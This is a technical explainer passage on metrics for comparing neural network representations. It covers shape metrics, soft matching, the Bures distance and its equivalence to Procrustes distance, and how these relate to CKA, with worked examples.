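The formula for P ends with a square root, which papers sometimes leave out. Without it, the triangle inequality fails. For a representation X with ‖CX‖ = 1, the Procrustes distance is 1 from X to 2X, 1 from 2X to 3X, and 2 from X to 3X, so the inequality holds with equality. The squared distances are 1, 1 and 4, which violate the inequality because 4 is greater than 1 + 1.

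Rescaling the matrices to norm 1 first makes X, 2X and 3X identical, but the triangle inequality can still fail. *Geometric Stability* (2026) rescales this way, divides the squared distance by the sum of the squared norms, and subtracts the result from 1 to get a "Procrustes similarity". The sum is 2, so the similarity equals cos θ*. One minus this similarity violates the triangle inequality for A, B and C, just as one minus CKA does.

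The squared form is harmless when the goal is only to make the distance small, because a distance and its square reach their minimum at the same place. *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025) uses the squared form to train a small network to reproduce the representations of a larger one.

### Generalized shape metrics

P and θ* belong to a larger family that Williams and colleagues call generalized shape metrics. To build one, a researcher chooses how to process each activation matrix and which group of orthogonal transformations to align over. The result is always a metric, but the choices determine which networks count as identical.

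**Permutations only.** The strictest version allows only reordering the neurons. Network B and its rotated copy ((u + v)/√2, (u − v)/√2) are then 1.08 apart, while P between them is 0. This version suits questions about what individual neurons respond to, but it requires networks of equal size. Trying every order is impractical, since even 20 neurons have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Finding the best one is a linear assignment problem, like matching N workers to N jobs at the lowest total cost, and standard algorithms solve it in O(N³) time. The full calculation takes O(MN² + N³) time, as for P.

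**Allowing all orthogonal transformations** gives P and θ*, which suit questions about the geometry of the whole population of neurons. P is better when the overall strength of the responses is meaningful, and θ* is better when it is not.

**Partial whitening.** Aligning with free linear transformations doesn't give a metric, but a researcher can get the same invariance by whitening each matrix first and then aligning with orthogonal transformations. In Williams and colleagues' formula, the setting α runs from 0 for full whitening to 1 for centering alone:

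X_α = CX(αI + (1 − α)(XᵀCX)^(−1/2))

The angle between aligned matrices is θ* at α = 1 and the metric version of CCA at α = 0. Network B and its stretched copy (u, 10v), whose size neuron responds ten times as strongly, are 39.3° apart at α = 1 and 0° apart at α = 0. Intermediate values of α give intermediate angles.

The intermediate angles depend on which formula one uses, because the paper's supplement gives a different one:

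X_α = X((1 − α)XᵀX + αI)^(−1/2)

Here X is already centered. The two formulas agree at both ends of the range of α but not in between. At α = 0.5, B and its stretched copy are 34.7° apart by the first formula and 9.6° apart by the second. A value of α therefore means little unless the paper also states its formula. With either formula, intermediate values of α also make the angle depend on the overall scale of the activations, which θ* does not, because α mixes a fixed identity matrix with a matrix that grows with the activations.

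A value of α near 0 is suitable for testing whether two layers carry the same linearly readable information. Lange and colleagues chose α = 0 to compare layers of different types and shapes because they considered a measure with more invariances easier to interpret in that setting. However, full whitening is fragile because it divides the responses in every direction by their standard deviation, including directions that contain almost only noise, and it is impossible if any direction has no variance. Williams and colleagues write that some regularization, meaning α above 0, is typically necessary in practice. Stronger whitening also requires more probe inputs before the distance stabilizes.

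A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position in an image. Its response to one image is an array of height h, width w and c channels, one per filter. The simplest approach is to flatten this array into a row of h × w × c numbers and compute P as usual, but the alignment can then mix any position with any other. Scrambling the positions in the same way for every image destroys the spatial layout, yet it does not change the distance, because it is an orthogonal transformation of the flattened rows.

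Williams and colleagues instead apply the same orthogonal transformation to the channels at every position, and allow the whole pattern to shift up, down or sideways. In a demonstration with images of handwritten digits, this metric distinguished scrambled patterns from intact ones but did not change when the whole pattern shifted. Trying every shift is slow, and in a pair of networks that classify small photographs, the best shifts were typically close to zero, so Williams and colleagues recommend leaving shifts out. Each position in each image is then treated as a separate row, which gives a matrix with M × h × w rows and only c columns.

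Using one column per channel also requires much less computation. A layer with 32 × 32 positions and 128 channels has 131,072 columns when flattened, so the N³ term in the operation count is about 2 × 10¹⁵. With 128 columns, one per channel, the term is about 2 million.

| Version | Treats as identical | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations only | reordered neurons | responses of individual neurons, in networks of equal size |
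| P | also rotated or reflected responses, and added constants | geometry of the population, including its scale |
| θ* | also responses multiplied by one positive factor | geometry of the population, without its scale |
| Full whitening (α = 0) | any invertible linear mixing of neurons, and added constants | linearly readable information |
| Convolutional, without shifts | channels rotated or reflected in the same way at every position, and constants added to a channel | image networks in which spatial layout matters |

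### Matching single neurons in networks of different sizes

Before shape distances were applied to neural networks, researchers were already pairing up individual neurons. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) correlated the units of two image networks and paired them in two ways. One-to-one matching gives every unit its own partner, while semi-matching gives each unit the most similar partner, even if several units share it. In the first layer, the two methods agreed for most units, especially those with high correlations. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much less similar. For example, if one network has six similar filters and the other has only five, one-to-one matching gives the sixth an almost unrelated partner.

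Semi-matching avoids this problem but favors large networks. Network B has one neuron that perfectly matches A's neuron and another that perfectly matches C's. B therefore scores 1 with both networks while A and C score 0 with each other, which is the same pattern that made mean CCA fail.

Khosla and Williams solve both problems in *Soft Matching Distance* by letting neurons split their matches. They describe the calculation as a transport problem. Each neuron in X is a warehouse that holds 1/N_X of the material, and each neuron in Y is a warehouse that needs 1/N_Y of it. Moving one unit of material from neuron i to neuron j costs ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖², the squared distance between their responses. A transport plan T lists how much goes from each neuron to each other one, and the distance is the square root of the cost of the cheapest plan:

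d(X, Y) = √( min Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² )

When the networks have the same size, splitting never lowers the cost, so the best plan is a one-to-one matching, and the distance is the permutation distance divided by √N. When the sizes differ, some neurons have to be split. Half of the material from A's only neuron goes to B's color neuron, at a cost of 0, and half goes to B's size neuron, at a cost of ½ × 2 = 1, so the distance is 1. A matching correlation score, which averages the correlations over the plan, is 0.5 between A and B, whereas semi-matching gives 1. The distance is a metric because it is a case of the Wasserstein distance, a standard metric between probability distributions. Given the distances between neurons, computing it takes O(N³ log N) time for two networks with N neurons each.

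For A, B and C, the soft matching distances are 1, 1 and √2, the same as the Procrustes distances. The two measures differ for B and its rotated copy, where the soft matching distance is 0.77 and P is 0. They differ in the opposite direction if we duplicate every neuron in B. The soft matching distance between B and the larger network is 0, because the proportions of color and size neurons are unchanged, but P is 0.59, because the larger network has stronger responses overall.

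### Do networks agree on individual neurons?

A rotation-invariant distance can't distinguish networks with similar individual neurons from networks with only similar geometry. Khosla and Williams tested for similarity between individual neurons by gradually rotating one network's activations toward a random orientation and computing the soft matching correlation with another network at each step. If the directions of the neurons were arbitrary, the rotation would not change the correlation.

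The correlation was highest with no rotation and fell gradually as the rotation increased. This happened in both early and late layers of image-classification networks that began from different random weights, and also when the two networks had different designs or learned from different image collections. So separately trained networks tend to develop similar neurons, though far from identical ones.

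This weakens the argument that the choice of directions doesn't matter because the next layer's weights can undo any invertible mixing. Khosla and Williams point out that many networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, such as replacing negative values with zero. If the responses are rotated before this step, the next layer's weights can't generally undo the effect. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) instead argues that the constraints of the task itself can produce preferred directions.

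Language models show the same effect, but it is small. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) gave 627 sentences to twelve models. For every unit in one model, they found the most correlated unit in another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. It averaged 0.27 with the models' own units and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The drop occurred in all twelve pairs of models, so it is unlikely to be chance. More than nine tenths of the correlation remained after the rotation, so most of what this matching detects in language models doesn't depend on the particular units. An optimized rotation gave better matches than the models' own units, so de Varda and colleagues call the units' directions "partially canonical".

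Soft matching can also separate models that a looser measure rates as similar. Khosla and Williams compared four image-classification networks with brain scans of people viewing 1,000 photographs. Linear regression from the networks to the brain ranked all the combinations of network and brain region similarly. With soft matching, the networks fitted the ventral visual stream, which supports object recognition, better than two other visual pathways. Convolutional networks also fitted it better than transformers did. Khosla and Williams note that this agrees with what neuroscientists would expect, which is encouraging but doesn't independently show that the ranking is right. Each scanned point pools the activity of many neurons, so these results concern small patches of brain tissue, not single cells.

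A low soft matching score can have more than one cause. One is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) points out that two networks may contain the same features in different arrangements, which lowers a neuron-by-neuron score. Noise can also lower the score, because soft matching has to match every neuron, including those that respond erratically. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) lets some neurons stay unmatched, and in its simulations the correct matches survived the addition of outliers. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the transport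 idea to whole networks, matching layers to layers and neurons to neurons at the same time.

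## What is the Bures distance, and why does it equal a shape distance?

Shape distances compare two activation matrices after aligning their neurons. The Bures distance compares two kernel matrices, which don't contain the neurons, so it needs no alignment. The two calculations always give the same number.

### Fidelity, Bures distance and NBS

The Bures distance applies to positive semidefinite matrices, which are symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it preserves.) Every kernel matrix is positive semidefinite, and its eigenvalues measure how much the responses vary in different directions. Such a matrix K has exactly one positive semidefinite square root, K^(1/2), which gives K when multiplied by itself. The fidelity F, the Bures distance B and the normalized Bures similarity (NBS) are

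F(K_X, K_Y) = Tr[(K_X^(1/2) K_Y K_X^(1/2))^(1/2)]

B(K_X, K_Y) = √(Tr K_X + Tr K_Y − 2F(K_X, K_Y))

NBS(K_X, K_Y) = F(K_X, K_Y) / √(Tr K_X · Tr K_Y)

For two matrices with a single entry each, 4 and 9, the fidelity is √(4 · 9) = 6 and the Bures distance is √(4 + 9 − 12) = 1, which is the difference between the square roots, 2 and 3. If the entries are variances, the Bures distance is the difference between the standard deviations. The nested square roots in the fidelity extend this to matrices that stretch space along different axes.

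NBS runs from 0 to 1 and ignores overall scale. If we divide each kernel matrix by its trace, NBS equals 1 − ½B². (Harvey and colleagues print one of the two traces incorrectly in this formula.) So 1 − NBS, like 1 − CKA, is half of a squared distance and is not a metric. The arccos of NBS is a metric.

### Quantum states and moving Gaussians

The Bures distance dates from a 1969 paper by the mathematician Donald Bures, and it became a standard tool in quantum information theory. A quantum state is a positive semidefinite matrix with a trace of 1, and fidelity measures how hard two states are to tell apart. Any measurement has outcome probabilities pᵢ for one state and qᵢ for the other. The overlap of these two lists, Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), is 1 if they are identical and 0 if no outcome can occur for both states. The fidelity is the smallest overlap over all measurements. Some physicists define fidelity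 as the square of this quantity, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

A kernel matrix divided by its trace fits the same definition, although the network is not a quantum system. Network A's matrix corresponds to a pure "color" state, C's to a pure "size" state, and B's to an equal mixture of the two. A measurement with the outcomes "color" and "size" always gives color for A, and gives each outcome half the time for B. The overlap is √(1 · ½) = 0.707, which is the NBS of A and B.

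The Bures distance also appears in optimal transport, the theory behind soft matching. The 2-Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. For two Gaussians with mean zero and covariance matrices K_X and K_Y, this distance equals B(K_X, K_Y). In one dimension, for example, the best way to turn a mean-zero Gaussian with standard deviation 2 into one with standard deviation 3 is to multiply every point by 1.5, which gives a root-mean-square movement of 1.

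A neuron's centered responses to the M probe inputs are a point in M-dimensional space, so a layer of N neurons is a cloud of N points. Dividing the layer's kernel matrix by N gives the cloud's second-moment matrix, which describes its spread but not the positions of individual neurons. A lemma in Nietert and Kuhn (2026), *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, implies that the Bures distance between two second-moment matrices is never greater than the Wasserstein distance between the clouds. The soft matching distance is a Wasserstein distance between such clouds, so it can't be smaller than the Bures distance between the rescaled kernels. For A and B, the soft matching distance is 1 and the Bures distance is 0.765. The soft matching distance is larger because it has to match individual neurons, while the Bures distance depends only on the clouds' overall spread.

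### How NBS reached neural networks

NBS came to machine learning through work on word meanings. Muzellec and Cuturi (2018), in *Generalizing Point Embeddings using the Wasserstein Space of Elliptical Distributions*, represented each word as an ellipsoid-shaped probability distribution instead of a point. They scored the similarity of two words by adding the cosine between the distributions' centers and the NBS between their spreads, treating NBS as another cosine.

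In *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients*, Tang, Maddox and colleagues (2020) named the score and applied it to neural networks. They trained 33 image-classification networks, eleven on each of three datasets, two of small photographs and one of house numbers. For each layer, they computed one kernel matrix from the activations and another from the gradients, which show how to change each activation to reduce the network's error. They multiplied the two matrices entry by entry, then used CKA and NBS to compare the resulting matrices across networks. Both scores were higher for networks trained on the same dataset than for networks trained on different ones, and higher between the two photograph datasets than between either of them and the house numbers.

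Tang and colleagues nevertheless preferred CKA. They measured how much a network would need to adjust to a dataset and divided that by each score's normalizing factor. With CKA's factor, the result was highest for the dataset on which the network had trained, but with NBS's factor it was always highest for the dataset of house numbers. This is weak evidence against NBS in general, because they compared the normalizing factors rather than the similarity scores themselves, and they used kernels that mix activations with gradients.

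### The theorem and its proof

Harvey and colleagues prove that for any two activation matrices X and Y with the same probe inputs,

B(K_X, K_Y) = P(X, Y) and NBS(K_X, K_Y) = cos θ*(X, Y)

Writing out the squared distances shows what needs proving:

P² = ‖CX‖² + ‖CY‖² − 2‖XᵀCY‖_*

B² = Tr K_X + Tr K_Y − 2F(K_X, K_Y)

The first two terms match because the diagonal entries of K_X are the squared lengths of the rows of CX, which add up to ‖CX‖². So both equalities hold if the fidelity equals the nuclear norm of XᵀCY.

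The proof uses the fact that GH and HG have the same nonzero eigenvalues, even if G and H are not square. Suppose GHv = λv, where neither λ nor v is zero. Multiplying both sides on the left by H gives HG(Hv) = λ(Hv). Since GHv is nonzero, Hv is too, so λ is also an eigenvalue of HG. Swapping G and H proves the converse, and each nonzero eigenvalue occurs the same number of times in both products.

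Now let X and Y be centered already.

1. The singular values of XᵀY are the square roots of the eigenvalues of XᵀYYᵀX. The nuclear norm is the sum of these square roots.
2. Moving Xᵀ from the front of this product to the back gives YYᵀXXᵀ, which is K_Y K_X. Its nonzero eigenvalues are the same.
3. Splitting K_X into K_X^(1/2) K_X^(1/2) and moving one factor to the front gives K_X^(1/2) K_Y K_X^(1/2), again with the same nonzero eigenvalues.
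4. The fidelity is the trace of the square root of this last matrix, which is the sum of the square roots of its eigenvalues. This is the sum from step 1.

Step 2 removes the neuron dimension by replacing a matrix that has one row per neuron with one that has one row per probe input.

The result holds for the three small networks. Their kernel matrices are K_A = uuᵀ, K_C = vvᵀ and K_B = uuᵀ + vvᵀ. Since u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, each matrix is its own square root.

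| Pair | K_X^(1/2) K_Y K_X^(1/2) | F | B | NBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | uuᵀ | 1 | √(1 + 2 − 2) = 1 | 0.707 |
| B and C | vvᵀ | 1 | √(2 + 1 − 2) = 1 | 0.707 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | √(1 + 1 − 0) = √2 | 0 |

The B values are the Procrustes distances found earlier, and the NBS values are the cosines of 45°, 45° and 90°. The "linear heuristic" for which Williams and colleagues counted violations of the triangle inequality is therefore one minus NBS.

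Mathematicians already knew most of this, as Harvey and colleagues acknowledge. Masarotto, Panaretos and Zemel (2018) proved in *Procrustes Metrics on Covariance Operators and Optimal Transportation of Gaussian Processes* that the Procrustes distance between two covariances equals the Wasserstein distance between the corresponding Gaussians, including in infinitely many dimensions. They built on work by Ian Dryden and colleagues, who had used the Procrustes distance to compare covariance matrices, and by Davide Pigoli and colleagues, who had extended it to infinite dimensions. Tang and colleagues had written NBS as a sum of singular values, which is the formula for cos θ*, without mentioning shape distances. Harvey and colleagues' contribution was to recognize that two scores already in use for comparing networks were the same.

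### Uhlmann's theorem

The proof shows that the two formulas agree, and a theorem by the physicist Armin Uhlmann helps explain why. Many activation matrices share the same kernel matrix, since orthogonal transformations leave it unchanged. Uhlmann's theorem states that the fidelity is the largest overlap between any two activation matrices that are consistent with the two kernels:

F(K_X, K_Y) = max Tr[XᵀY], over all X and Y with XXᵀ = K_X and YYᵀ = K_Y

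X and Y can have any number of columns, as long as it is the same for both and large enough to produce the two kernels. All activation matrices of a given width that produce K_Y are orthogonal transformations of one another, so searching through them is the same as searching for the best orthogonal alignment, as the Procrustes distance does. In the quantum version, each state describes part of a larger system, and the fidelity is the largest overlap between states of the larger system that are consistent with the two parts.

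For example, suppose we compare network A with a network whose only neuron is w = (u + v)/√2, which responds to a mixture of color and size. The square roots of their kernels are uuᵀ and wwᵀ. These are 4 × 4 matrices, so we can read each one as the activation matrix of a network with four neurons. Without alignment, their overlap is Tr[uuᵀwwᵀ] = (u · w)² = 0.5. The best alignment raises it to 0.707, which equals both the fidelity and the overlap between the original neurons, u · w. Comparing the square roots without alignment would therefore make the networks look less similar. The unaligned comparison gives the right answer only when K_X K_Y = K_Y K_X, as happens for A, B and C.

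### Networks of different sizes

Classical shape theory assumes that both objects have the same number of dimensions, so Williams and colleagues proposed two ways to match the sizes of different networks: add silent neurons to the smaller one, or reduce the larger one by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions of greatest variance. Harvey and colleagues point out that neither step is necessary, because both kernel matrices are M × M. The triangle inequality still holds for P and θ* when the sizes differ, because the theorem equates them with the Bures distance and the arccos of NBS, which are known to be metrics on positive semidefinite matrices.

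Adding silent neurons doesn't change the distance, because they contribute nothing to the kernel matrix. PCA does change it, but we can bound the change with a formula from Masarotto and colleagues. The squared distance between a kernel and its reduced version equals the discarded variance. Suppose two networks each have a total variance of 1 and we keep 99% of it. Each kernel is then √0.01 = 0.1 from its reduced version, so the distance between the two networks can change by up to 0.2, where the maximum distance is √2.

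Because the two formulas give the same distance, we can use whichever takes fewer operations. The Bures formula takes about M²N + M³, which is fewer than the Procrustes formula when there are more neurons than inputs. For the flattened convolutional layer with 131,072 columns and 1,000 probe inputs, the Bures formula reduces the largest term in the operation count from about 2 × 10¹⁵ to about 1.3 × 10¹¹.

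In a 2024 summary of their work, Harvey and colleagues add that the results extend to nonlinear kernels. A nonlinear kernel is the ordinary inner product of transformed responses, which may have infinitely many dimensions. The Bures distance between two such kernels equals the Procrustes distance between the transformed responses, so one can find this distance without computing the transformed responses themselves.

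### More inputs, more neurons

The inputs and neurons are often samples. A researcher may choose 1,000 images from many possible ones, and a neuroscientist may record a few hundred cells from a brain region that has far more. A useful distance should approach a fixed value as these samples grow. But P and B tend to grow with the size of the matrices, so Harvey and colleagues divide them by √(NM), assuming that both networks have N neurons.

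As the number of inputs M increases, the kernel matrices grow without limit, but XᵀCY keeps its size of N × N. If the inputs are random draws from a fixed source, XᵀCY/M converges to the true covariances between the two networks' neurons. The Procrustes formula then gives the limit:

√(1/N) · √(Tr Σ_X + Tr Σ_Y − 2‖Σ_XY‖_*)

Here Σ_X and Σ_Y are the true covariance matrices within each network, and Σ_XY is the true cross-covariance matrix between them. If the number of neurons N increases instead, the dimensions of XᵀCY grow without limit, but K_X/N and K_Y/N stay M × M. If the neurons are random draws from a larger population, these matrices converge too, and the Bures formula gives the limit. In each case, one formula has an obvious limit and, by the theorem, the other has the same limit. If M and N both increase, the limit is a Bures distance between infinite-dimensional covariance operators,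 though proving this takes more advanced mathematics.

For networks of different sizes, the natural version of the Bures distance divides each kernel matrix by the number of neurons in its network. The distance between network B and its copy with duplicated neurons then falls from 0.59 to 0, as in soft matching. NBS doesn't need this step because it doesn't depend on scale.

### Shortest paths between kernels

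The straight line between two aligned activation matrices has length P, so by the theorem it also gives a shortest path between their kernels. If Q is the best orthogonal transformation, the points on the line and their kernels are

X_t = (1 − t)CX + tCYQ and K_t = X_t X_tᵀ

As t goes from 0 to 1, K_t moves from K_X to K_Y along a path of length B. Every matrix on the path is positive semidefinite because it is the kernel of an activation matrix.

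The alternative is a straight line between the kernels themselves, (1 − t)K_X + tK_Y. For networks A and B, the two paths are

uuᵀ + t²vvᵀ (Bures) and uuᵀ + tvvᵀ (straight line)

Halfway along the Bures path, the size neuron responds at half strength, so its variance is a quarter of B's, compared with half of B's on the straight line. Both midpoints are possible networks. But if we extend the straight line backward past A to t = −0.5, the size neuron's variance is −0.5, which is impossible. The Bures path formula gives 0.25 there, so the matrix is still a valid kernel. However, Muzellec and Cuturi note that an extended path may no longer be the shortest. In this example, the kernels at t = −1 and t = 1 are both K_B, so the distance between them is zero, but the path between them has length 2.

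Harvey and colleagues write that optimizing CKA by gradient descent involves such straight-line extrapolation. This is a problem if the optimization changes the entries of a kernel matrix directly, but not if it changes a network's weights, because every step then produces real activations and therefore a valid kernel.

There can be more than one shortest path. Thanwerdas and Pennec (2022), in *Bures-Wasserstein minimizing geodesics between covariance matrices of different ranks*, show that the number depends on the ranks of the two matrices and of their product. (The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.) The path is unique if the rank of the product equals the smaller of the two matrices' ranks, as it does for A and B. For A and C, the product is zero and there are infinitely many shortest paths. Their midpoints are

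(uuᵀ + vvᵀ + c(uvᵀ + vuᵀ))/4

where c can be any number from −1 to 1. At c = 1, the midpoint is a network with one neuron that responds to both color and size. At c = 0, it is a network with separate color and size neurons at half strength. So the distance between two networks is always well defined, but a "network halfway between them" may not be.

For matrices of a fixed size, a sequence converges in the Bures distance exactly when it converges in the Euclidean distance. This no longer holds if the size can grow. Masarotto and colleagues give the example of a matrix with n eigenvalues of 1/n. With n = 10,000, its Euclidean distance from the zero matrix is 0.01, but its Bures distance is 1, because the 10,000 small variances add up to 1.

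### Kernels or covariances?

The Bures distance can also compare covariance matrices between neurons, which have N rows and columns, but it then measures something different. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (Krishnagopal, 2026) uses it this way to follow a single network through training. The paper defines tortuosity as the length of the network's path divided by the direct distance between its start and end. This ratio is at least 1 by the triangle inequality. Paths were less direct when the task required combining more input factors.

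For very small changes, the squared Bures distance is a quarter of the quantum Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the covariance matrix is to each input feature. In one of Krishnagopal's experiments, only two of eight input features mattered for the task, and their share of the sensitivity rose from 22% before training to 93% after.

The Bures distance between neuron covariance matrices does not equal the Procrustes distance between activations. It changes when one network's neurons are rotated, and it doesn't depend on which inputs cause which responses. Networks A and C each have one neuron with a variance of 1, so their covariance matrices are identical and the Bures distance between those matrices is zero, even though one network responds to color and the other to size. The Bures distance between their kernel matrices is √2.

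### The affine-invariant distance

The Bures distance is not the only metric designed for positive semidefinite matrices. Shahbazi, Shirali and colleagues (2020), in *Using distance on the Riemannian manifold to compare representations*, proposed another one for comparing brain activity and networks:

d(K_X, K_Y) = √(Σ log² σᵢ)

Here the σᵢ are the eigenvalues of K_X⁻¹K_Y. The formula follows from requiring that the distance stay the same when K_X and K_Y are replaced by GK_XGᵀ and GK_YGᵀ, for any invertible matrix G. Choosing G = K_X^(−1/2) turns K_X into the identity, so we only need to define the distance from the identity to each matrix. Shahbazi and colleagues define it as the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of the matrix's eigenvalues.

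The metric is called "affine-invariant" because of this property, but the name can be misleading here. Replacing K_X by GK_XGᵀ corresponds to replacing the activation matrix X by GX, which mixes the probe inputs. Unlike CCA, the metric is not invariant to arbitrary linear mixing of the neurons.

The affine-invariant distance depends on ratios of variances, while the Bures distance depends on differences between standard deviations. Doubling a variance from 1 to 2 or from 0.001 to 0.002 gives the same affine-invariant distance, log 2 ≈ 0.69, but the Bures distances are 0.41 and 0.013. Directions with very little variance, which may contain mostly noise, therefore have much more influence on the affine-invariant distance than on the Bures distance.

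A variance of zero makes the ratio infinite or undefined. Centered kernel matrices always have at least one zero eigenvalue, because each neuron's centered responses add up to zero, so the formula can't be applied to them directly. *Riemannian Distances*, from the documentation of the widely used RSA software package rsatoolbox, describes a solution in which the response to one input is subtracted from all the others and that input is then dropped, leaving a matrix with M − 1 rows and columns. The choice of input doesn't matter, because switching to another is an invertible change of a kind that doesn't affect the distance.

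This removes only the zero eigenvalue that centering causes. With 500 neurons and 10,000 probe inputs, the reduced matrix has 9,999 eigenvalues, and at least 9,499 of them are still zero. The matrices for A, B and C also remain singular. When comparing a model with data, rsatoolbox mixes an estimate of the measurement noise into the model's matrix, in the proportion that minimizes the distance. That suits brain recordings, which are noisy and often involve few inputs. The rsatoolbox example has six inputs and 100 measurement channels. A deterministic network has no such noise to estimate.

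The Bures distance is finite for singular matrices, so it needs no such repair unless a training procedure minimizes it. In that case, the difficulty is that the distance has no gradient at some singular matrices, just as √x has no slope at x = 0. Muzellec and Cuturi avoid this by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to each matrix.

In simulations and brain-imaging data, Shahbazi and colleagues found that the affine-invariant distance was less susceptible to sampling bias and gave more consistent results within each person than CKA, the Euclidean distance between matrices and three kinds of correlation. They did not test the Bures distance, so their results do not show which of the two metrics is more reliable when both can be computed.

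## How do these distances differ from centered kernel alignment?

NBS and CKA both compare kernel matrices, but they use different matrix norms, as Harvey and colleagues show by writing both in terms of XᵀY. For centered activation matrices X and Y,

NBS = ‖XᵀY‖_* / √(‖K_X‖_* · ‖K_Y‖_*)

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖K_X‖ · ‖K_Y‖)

The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* of a kernel matrix is its trace, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The numerator of NBS is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, while the numerator of CKA is the sum of their squares. If both networks have variance s (the kernel's eigenvalue) in a shared direction, that direction adds s to the NBS numerator and s² to the CKA numerator.

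### One strong direction and many weak ones

Suppose two networks share one direction of variance 100, and each also has 1,000 private directions of variance 1 in which the other doesn't respond at all. Then

CKA = 100² / (100² + 1,000 · 1²) = 0.91

NBS = 100 / (100 + 1,000 · 1) = 0.09

In this case, NBS is the shared direction's share of each network's variance, which is 9%. CKA is that direction's share of the squared variance, which is 91%. The angle between the networks is 25° by CKA and 85° by the Riemannian shape distance.

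The two values swap if the networks instead share the 1,000 directions of variance 1 and each has a private direction of variance 100. NBS is then 1,000/1,100 = 0.91 and CKA is 1,000/11,000 = 0.09. CKA can therefore be higher or lower than NBS, depending mostly on whether the strongest directions match.

Which score is more useful depends on what the weak directions contain. CKA discounts these directions, which is appropriate if they contain only noise but can make it miss a large difference between two networks if they contain many faint but meaningful features. CKA and the shape distance gave the same angles for networks A, B and C because every eigenvalue of their kernels is 0 or 1, and squaring leaves those values unchanged.

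CKA is also more sensitive to duplicated neurons. *Contravariance Theory* uses duplication to show that CKA can approach zero for networks that compute the same function. Suppose one network has 100 color neurons and one size neuron, and another has one color neuron and 100 size neurons. CCA rates them as identical because each network's responses are an exact linear function of the other's. CKA and NBS both penalize the different proportions, but their CKA is 200/10,001 = 0.02, while their NBS is 20/101 = 0.20.

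### Bounds between the two scores

The ratio between the nuclear and Frobenius norms of a matrix lies between 1 and the square root of the matrix's rank. Applying this to each norm in the two formulas gives Harvey and colleagues' bounds:

CKA / √(r_X · r_Y) ≤ NBS² ≤ min(r_X, r_Y) · CKA

Here r_X and r_Y are the ranks of the kernels. If both ranks are 1, the bounds meet and NBS² = CKA. For example, network A and the network whose only neuron is the mixture w have an NBS of 0.707 and a CKA of 0.5. For large networks the bounds are very loose. In the example with one strong shared direction, both ranks are 1,001, so for a CKA of 0.91 the bounds allow any NBS from 0.03 to 1. In simulations with randomly generated kernels, Harvey and colleagues found that the two scores could differ by a factor of two or three, and concluded that researchers shouldn't treat them as interchangeable.

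A tighter relation, which doesn't involve the ranks, appears if we take the square root of each kernel before computing CKA. Write CKA_½ for the CKA of K_X^(1/2) and K_Y^(1/2). Then

1 − NBS ≤ 1 − CKA_½ ≤ √(1 − NBS²)

The left inequality follows from Uhlmann's theorem, because CKA_½ compares the square roots without aligning them first. The right inequality follows from two bounds on T, the nuclear norm of the difference between the kernels after each is divided by its own trace. T is at most 2√(1 − NBS²) by one of the Fuchs–van de Graaf inequalities from quantum information theory. T is at least the squared Frobenius distance between the two square roots, which is 2 − 2CKA_½, by the Powers–Størmer inequality.

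For example, if NBS is 0.99, CKA_½ lies between 0.86 and 0.99. In the shared-direction example, the two kernels commute, so no alignment is needed and CKA_½ equals NBS exactly. Taking the square root turns the variance of 100 into 10, and the CKA formula squares it back to 100. So the gap between CKA and NBS in that example comes entirely from the squaring. In general, the alignment of the square roots also contributes.

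### CKA as average agreement between readouts

The two scores use different norms. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) also interpret CKA in terms of what a network's responses can be used for. A linear readout is a weighted sum of a layer's neurons, which a later layer or a downstream brain region can easily compute. They measure how closely the best linear readouts from two networks agree, averaged over many possible targets.

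A target z is a list of M numbers, one for each probe input, such as 1 for every red picture and −1 for every blue one. With X and Y centered, the calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the weights w that maximize (1/M) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀG_X w. The first term rewards a readout that matches the target, and the second is a penalty, set by a matrix G_X that the researcher chooses.
2. Setting the gradient to zero gives w = (1/M) G_X⁻¹Xᵀz. The readout is Xw = K̃_X z, where K̃_X = (1/M) X G_X⁻¹ Xᵀ is a rescaled kernel matrix.
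3. Do the same for Y and take the inner product of the two readouts, zᵀK̃_X K̃_Y z.
4. Average over random targets. If the target values have variance 1 and are uncorrelated across inputs, the average is Tr[K̃_X K̃_Y].

The last expression is the numerator of CKA, with rescaled kernels in place of the original ones. Different penalties give different measures. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams consider penalties of the form

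G_X = a · XᵀX/M + b · I

where a penalizes strong readout signals and b penalizes large weights. With a = 1 and b above zero, this is ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a linear model with restrained weights.

| Measure | a | b | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0 | any positive number | average agreement, divided by its maximum |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 1 | 0 | average agreement, divided by its maximum |
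| GULP | 1 | λ, a positive number | root of the average squared difference between readouts |

The maximum here is the geometric mean of each network's agreement with itself. The CCA entry assumes networks of equal size and averages the squared canonical correlations rather than the correlations. When a = 0, the average squared difference between the readouts is the squared Euclidean distance between the kernels, up to a constant. Its square root is the centered kernel distance (CKD) that Xiong and colleagues study, which is a metric and the unnormalized counterpart of CKA.

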